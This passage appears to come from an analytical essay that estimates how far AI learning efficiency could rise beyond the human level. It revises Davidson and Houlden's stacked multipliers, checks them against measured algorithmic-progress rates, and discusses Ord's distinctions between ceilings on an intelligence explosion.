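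Davidson and Houlden's range of 4 to 10 OOMs doesn't match any row of the table. Its top is below the 95th percentile even if the factors are independent, in which case the total has about a one in four chance of exceeding 10 OOMs. Its bottom is below the 5th percentile even if all the factors move together. The range makes sense as a rough allowance for overlap, but it has no stated probability of containing the total.

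They add extremes again when they combine the two steps of the estimate. They add the 2 to 6 OOMs for catching up with human learning to the 4 to 10 for going beyond it, then treat every total from 6 to 16 as equally likely. That gives a 20 per cent chance of more than 14 OOMs. If each step were spread evenly over its range and the two were independent, the chance would be only about 8 per cent, because a total that high requires both steps to be large. Independence is a reasonable assumption, since the main uncertainty in the first step is the brain's rate of computation, which cancels out of the second. The choice matters most for the extreme forecasts, which need a very high ceiling.

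### Putting every gain into one equation

An estimator can avoid most of these problems by deciding how each improvement affects learning before giving it a number. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) does this for data quality by adding a quality score, Q, to the data term of the Chinchilla formula. Fully clean and representative data scores 1, and worse data scores lower. If 10 per cent of the tokens are corrupted, Q could be 0.9.

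They reason that poor data acts like a smaller amount of good data. In a simple task where each example has one of two labels, a dataset with 10 per cent of its labels randomly reversed is about as useful as a correctly labelled dataset 64 per cent of its size. They also added different amounts of noise to training data for translation and text prediction, and found that the loss changed predictably with the quality of the data.

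Q can't exceed 1 in the equation, so cleaning all the data can help only as much as the existing flaws hurt. A 300X gain over human study material would therefore mean that the useful content of that material was equivalent to only a third of one per cent of its volume. An estimator has to let quality rise above the human level to include AI-written material that is better than anything humans have produced.

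The same approach works for the other factors. In the equation below, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of data points, and a and b are the exponents of the Chinchilla formula:

loss = E + A/(vN)^a + B/(qD)^b

computation = kND

Here q is how much a learner gains from an average data point, v is how much an average parameter contributes, and k is the number of operations per parameter for each data point. For human learning, v and q are both 1. If better material raises q to 10 and a better learning rule raises v to 3, a developer can reach the same loss with a tenth as much data and a third as many parameters, which cuts computation by a factor of 30. Halving k as well would cut it by another factor of two. Gains in v, q and k therefore multiply exactly when the estimator measures them as reductions in data, parameters and operations at the same loss.

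Correcting undertraining changes the balance between N and D, not v, q or k. The size of this correction depends on how much useful experience the human had, so the estimator has to calculate it after adjusting for relevance. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for better data. The equation fits this finding, since a model of a given size needs fewer tokens if it learns more from each one.

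The whole procedure takes four steps:

1. Assign each gain to one place in the equation: the balance between N and D, or the value of q, v or k. If an improvement could go in two places, choose one and exclude it from the other.
2. Remove any gain that doesn't increase what a learner gets from each operation in training.
3. Combine factors that describe the same improvement, keeping the larger range, and multiply the rest.
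4. State how strongly the remaining factors are correlated, and give a percentile range instead of the product of the extremes.

The next table applies the first three steps to Davidson and Houlden's ranges and to the revised ranges from the earlier discussion of each factor. All values are in OOMs.

| Factor | Place in the equation | Treatment | Davidson and Houlden | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
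| Undertraining | Balance of N and D | Calculate after discounting irrelevant experience | 1 to 5 | 0 to 3 |
| Relevance | q | Keep | 0.5 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Data quality | q | Judge on relevant material only | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.2 to 1.5 |
| Physical constraints | v or k | Include backpropagation and weight sharing here only | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Fundamental improvements | v, q or k | Include the gain from human variation | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
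| Variation between humans | v, q or k | Merge into fundamental improvements | – | – |
| Coordination | None | Remove, because it helps models that have finished training | – | – |
| Sum of the extremes | | | 2.9 to 12.0 | 0.4 to 7.7 |

Removing coordination and merging human variation lowers Davidson and Houlden's total by 1 OOM at the low end and 2 OOMs at the high end. Using the lower ranges for individual factors reduces it by another 2.5 OOMs at the low end and 4.3 OOMs at the high end.

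For the fourth step, the revised factors give a middle 90 per cent range of about 2.2 to 5.8 OOMs if they are independent, and 0.7 to 7.3 if they all rise and fall together. The midpoint is 4 OOMs in both cases. The same method applied to Davidson and Houlden's ranges gives 5.2 to 9.7 OOMs if the factors are independent and 3.4 to 11.5 if they rise and fall together, with a midpoint of 7.4.

The revised sum of the high values, 7.7 OOMs, still includes the 30X placeholder for fundamental improvements. An estimator who leaves out that guess should restore human variation as a separate factor of up to 10X, which lowers the sum to 7.2 OOMs. Gains that grow with scale don't fit in the table because they have no fixed multiplier.

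Multiplying the high values as upward gains may also overstate the total. Putting them all into the Chinchilla formula, with one data point per second and 1e24 FLOP, gives about 5.5 to 5.8 OOMs instead of 7.7, depending on whether the gain from relevance repairs a flaw in human experience or improves on it. The total is lower because, in the formula, a brain short of data benefits more from extra experience than a well-proportioned learner benefits from extra computation. This is a reason to treat 7.7 as a generous upper value, but not to replace it with 5.5, because nobody has tested the formula on a brain.

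## Checking the total against measured progress

Most of the numbers in a stacked total are judgements, so the total needs an outside check, and the obvious one is how fast AI software has actually improved. Davidson and Houlden raise this as a doubt about their own estimate. In the data they consulted, the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by about 2 OOMs in three years. They found no well-supported example of a much larger gain, yet their high value for improvements beyond human learning is 10 OOMs.

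The lack of larger gains is weaker evidence of a nearby ceiling than it seems, because the record is short. Two OOMs in three years is about 4.6X a year. At that rate, a gain of 10 OOMs would take 15 years, and OpenAI released GPT-2 only in 2019. Nobody could have observed a gain of that size yet, even if the ceiling were far away.

The GPT-2 figure is also a downward gain, while the estimate needs upward ones.

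### Testing for upward gains

Davidson proposes comparing the best model that could be trained today using as much computation as GPT-3 with the scaling curves of GPT-3's time. If the gain were 1,000X, researchers would have to extend the old curve three OOMs past GPT-3, where it might bend. They could avoid this by using less computation for the new model. If they trained it with 1e21 FLOP, they could train old-style models with up to 1e24 FLOP and observe any gain of up to 1,000X directly.

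A comparison in Epoch AI's newsletter comes closest to such a test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on the MMLU exam questions. The newsletter used the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much extra computation would have produced the same improvement, and got an efficiency gain of 2 to 5X a year. Over the roughly five years between the two models, that compounds to 40X to 4,000X, or 1.6 to 3.6 OOMs.

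This upward gain could therefore be larger than the 2 OOMs at GPT-2 level, though it took longer. The comparison has errors in both directions. The later GPT models had better software as well as more computation, so the method probably understates how much computation GPT-3's software would have needed. But gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, which takes extra computation each time it is used, and its developers may have chosen training data that suits exam questions.

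### Estimates of the yearly rate

Researchers have mostly estimated downward gains, either by fitting a formula to many models at once or by tracking the least compute any model needs to reach a fixed level of capability.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In this version, the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data each grow by a constant percentage every year. The two savings multiply, so if better software halved the parameters needed every 24 months and the data needed every 12, it would halve the computation needed every 8 months. The paper estimated that the computation needed actually halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7X a year, and plausibly anything from 1.8X to 6.4X.

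Estimates that hold the level of capability fixed measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly later developers match what others have already achieved. In 2025 the researcher Aaron Scher found a median of 16X a year this way. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's outputs without counting that model's computation.

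Such estimates often depend on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, training efficiency would increase by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

Two other estimates from 2025 used statistical models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combined many tests into a single capability scale, got 6X a year from its main method, and 10X and 20X from two others. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker got 3X a year. The table gives the ranges reported in Epoch AI's newsletter, and how long a gain of 10 OOMs would take at each central rate.

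| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Years to gain 10 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3X | 1.5 to 64X | 21 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3X | 2 to 40X | 21 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6X | 2 to 50X | 13 |
| Epoch AI newsletter's best guess | 10X | 2 to 50X | 10 |
| Scher | 16X | 2 to 200X | 8 |

The range for Ho and colleagues is wider than in their paper because it includes newer data. Along with the range, Scher gives an overall guess of 20X, slightly above the median. None of these estimates fully captures gains from training after the text-prediction stage, such as practice on problems with checkable answers, because developers publish too little about how much computation that training uses.

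The statistical models can also go wrong through their assumptions. The writer of Epoch AI's newsletter admits that one of their own papers treated every company's software as equally good at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower than the published estimate.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows how much this disagreement affects a forecast. The paper combines four estimates of efficiency progress, ranging from about 1.09X a year to 3.2X. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.09 and 1.17, so the highest is more than ten times the lowest. A software explosion occurs in 49 per cent of simulations that draw on the whole range. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty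 about whether one occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

The highest of the four rates, which gets half the weight, comes from the falling price of running models at a fixed score. It measures how efficiently models run, so it can't be used to check how efficiently AI could learn. Tadepalli's simulations also put no limit on progress, so the 49 per cent concerns only whether progress would accelerate, not how far it could go.

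### Gains that depend on scale

Tadepalli's lowest rate, 1.09X a year, comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the study that found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with computation. Its measurements, extended to the largest training runs of 2023, imply a total gain of 6,930X since 2012, or about 2.2X a year. Changes whose benefit grows with scale contribute a factor of 2,700 to this total. All other changes contribute a factor of only 2.6 over the 11 years, which gives the 1.09X rate. At that rate, 10 OOMs would take about 265 years.

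The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude, and most of the rest comes from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data. For models trained with only 1e16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period may have been just 20X, less than the improvement in hardware over the same years.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was worth about 7X at 1e25 FLOP, with an interval from 3X to 46X. Their formula assumed that the transformer lowered the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it could not show the growing advantage that the later experiments found. Those experiments imply a gain of nearly 600X (72% of 6,930X, measured in OOMs), but this estimate relies on extrapolating far beyond the models they trained.

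For a software explosion, the cause of past gains matters as much as their size. If developers got most of their efficiency gains by running a few old ideas on ever more computation, those gains will stop when the number of chips stops growing. A company that already trains with 1e28 FLOP already has the gains the transformer offers at that scale. It could still make a large gain at once by finding another change like the transformer. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that such discoveries are probably hard, because researchers would otherwise have made more of them, and gives about a 15 per cent chance to 5 OOMs of software progress in a single year once AI automates AI research.

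Scale can't be the whole explanation, though. According to the same newsletter, models improved over the year before it appeared without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than scale does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did not measure gains from better data in its own experiments and left out later stages of training. Its rate of 1.09X a year is therefore too low as an estimate of all software progress, but it is a reason not to assume that the recent pace would continue on fixed hardware.

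### Why a rate says little about a distant ceiling

A simple growth curve shows how late a ceiling can become visible. In logistic growth, progress starts out exponential and slows as it nears a limit:

growth rate = k(1 − A/K)

Here A is the current efficiency, K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below the ceiling. If software far below the ceiling improves 3X a year, it still improves 2.97X a year when the ceiling is 2 OOMs away (A/K = 0.01) and 2.7X a year when it is 1 OOM away. Ho and colleagues' interval of 1.8X to 6.4X includes all three rates, so we could not detect a ceiling only ten times above current software from their data.

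Davidson and Houlden assume a more gradual slowdown, in which r, the return on research effort, falls a little with each doubling of software. If r falls from 1.2 to zero over 11 OOMs, the middle of their range, it falls by about 0.03 per doubling. If it had already been falling at that pace before ASARA, ten years of software improving 3X a year would have lowered it by about 0.5. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which is far too wide for us to detect such a change.

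Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress by comparing the periods before and after several dates between 2016 and 2020. They found no clear slowdown, but they could have missed a modest one with the data they had.

A more basic problem is that all this progress was below the human level. On the baseline assumptions, even ASARA, which nobody has built, needs 10,000 times as much computation as a person. The record therefore covers only part of the estimate's first step, catching up with human learning, and none of its second, surpassing it. Developers may have been adopting methods that brains already use, or supplying missing data. Such gains could end near the human level or continue past it.

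Ho and colleagues' trend implies a gain of about 22,000X, or 4.3 OOMs, between 2014 and 2023. If the trend is right, the limit must be at least that far above the software of 2014. But they caution that they never observed a gain as large as 10,000X in their data, and that they have no good evidence that very small models could match much larger ones by using every modern method.

Research staffs also grew quickly while AI improved at these past rates. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If that return stayed constant, another 4 OOMs would take about 12 doublings, or roughly 5,000 times all the research done so far. Ten OOMs would take about 31 doublings, or two billion times. A large number of AI researchers might supply that much effort, but a ceiling on efficiency would make the return fall.

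### Comparisons with other technologies

Other technologies have improved by as much as the stacked totals require. The cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, or roughly 1.7X a year for 36 years. But this was a gain in cost, not in learning, and the reader who gave the example admitted that it was somewhat cherry-picked. Davidson added that transistors began far behind what evolution had produced, whereas the second step of the estimate starts at the brain's level. The fall in transistor costs is a fair comparison for AI catching up with people, but it offers little guidance beyond that point.

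Davidson chose energy efficiency as a comparison that does start from the brain. The brain performs 5e13 FLOP per joule, while Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, allows 3e19. The brain therefore falls almost 6 orders of magnitude short of the limit, even though evolution had strong reasons to save energy.

This comparison is weak too. The gap depends on the brain's rate of computation, and Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second puts it anywhere from 3.8 to 7.8 OOMs. Cannell argues that a conventional machine of the brain's size could recover only about one OOM of this gap, because it also has to send signals reliably along wires. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but nobody has derived a minimum number of operations for learning a profession. We therefore can't use six OOMs of room in energy efficiency to estimate the room in learning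 efficiency.

Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under fixed constraints, is a closer match because its progress came from software. One study that Ho and colleagues cite found that programs for it became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. Another found that better algorithms made them only about 9 times faster between 2001 and 2020. The yearly gain fell from about 2.7X, the same as Ho and colleagues' rate for language models, to about 1.1X. Extending the first trend to 2020 would have overestimated the speedup by many orders of magnitude.

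However, the average speed-up misses part of the later progress, because the biggest advance was in solving problems that earlier programs could not finish at all. That is closer to an upward gain. Progress varies just as widely in other fields. A survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that 30 to 43 per cent had improved faster than hardware on moderately large problems, while many others had hardly improved.

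### Which ceiling the estimate describes

All these comparisons assume a single ceiling. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) distinguishes several limits that could stop an intelligence explosion at different levels.

One is a limit on intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn new facts, could lose an unfair game, and could not predict some chaotic systems. Near this limit, better software would save computation without adding much ability, so large downward gains could remain after upward gains had run out.

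A lower limit is the most intelligence anyone could get from a given amount of resources. Davidson and Houlden's effective limits are the software part of this, which is what the best possible program could learn from a fixed number of operations.

The limit of an algorithmic paradigm, the general approach that developers are using, may be lower still. Ord notes that even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what some other method could do with the same computation. On a smaller scale, someone who extended the scaling curve for LSTMs in 2016 would have predicted far less progress than transformers later delivered.

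A paradigm limit would reduce the brain-based estimate by lowering its upper endpoint. Suppose the best possible software learns 4 OOMs more efficiently than humans, the midpoint of the revised ranges, and ASARA starts 4 OOMs below humans. Software then has 8 OOMs left to improve. That falls to 5 if the best neural network that today's chips can train is only 1 OOM more efficient than a brain. It falls to 3 if such networks level off at a tenth of human efficiency, and the whole second step, from human efficiency to the best possible software, is then out of reach unless AI researchers find a different approach. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, progress starts to slow after a sixth of the distance, so it would accelerate for about 1.3 OOMs if there are 8 to go and 0.5 if there are 3.

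The brain demonstrates that human-level efficiency is physically possible, but a network trained by backpropagation may not be able to reach it, so we can't tell from the brain alone which case applies. Some factors also depend on the paradigm more than others. Developers can add experience or choose better material without changing their basic approach, but fundamental improvements may require a new approach.

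Ord adds that gaps in the training data, or weaknesses in the AI that starts the process, could halt progress before it reaches any of these limits. Much of what experts know is hard to put into words, so even a very efficient learner might never find it in its data.
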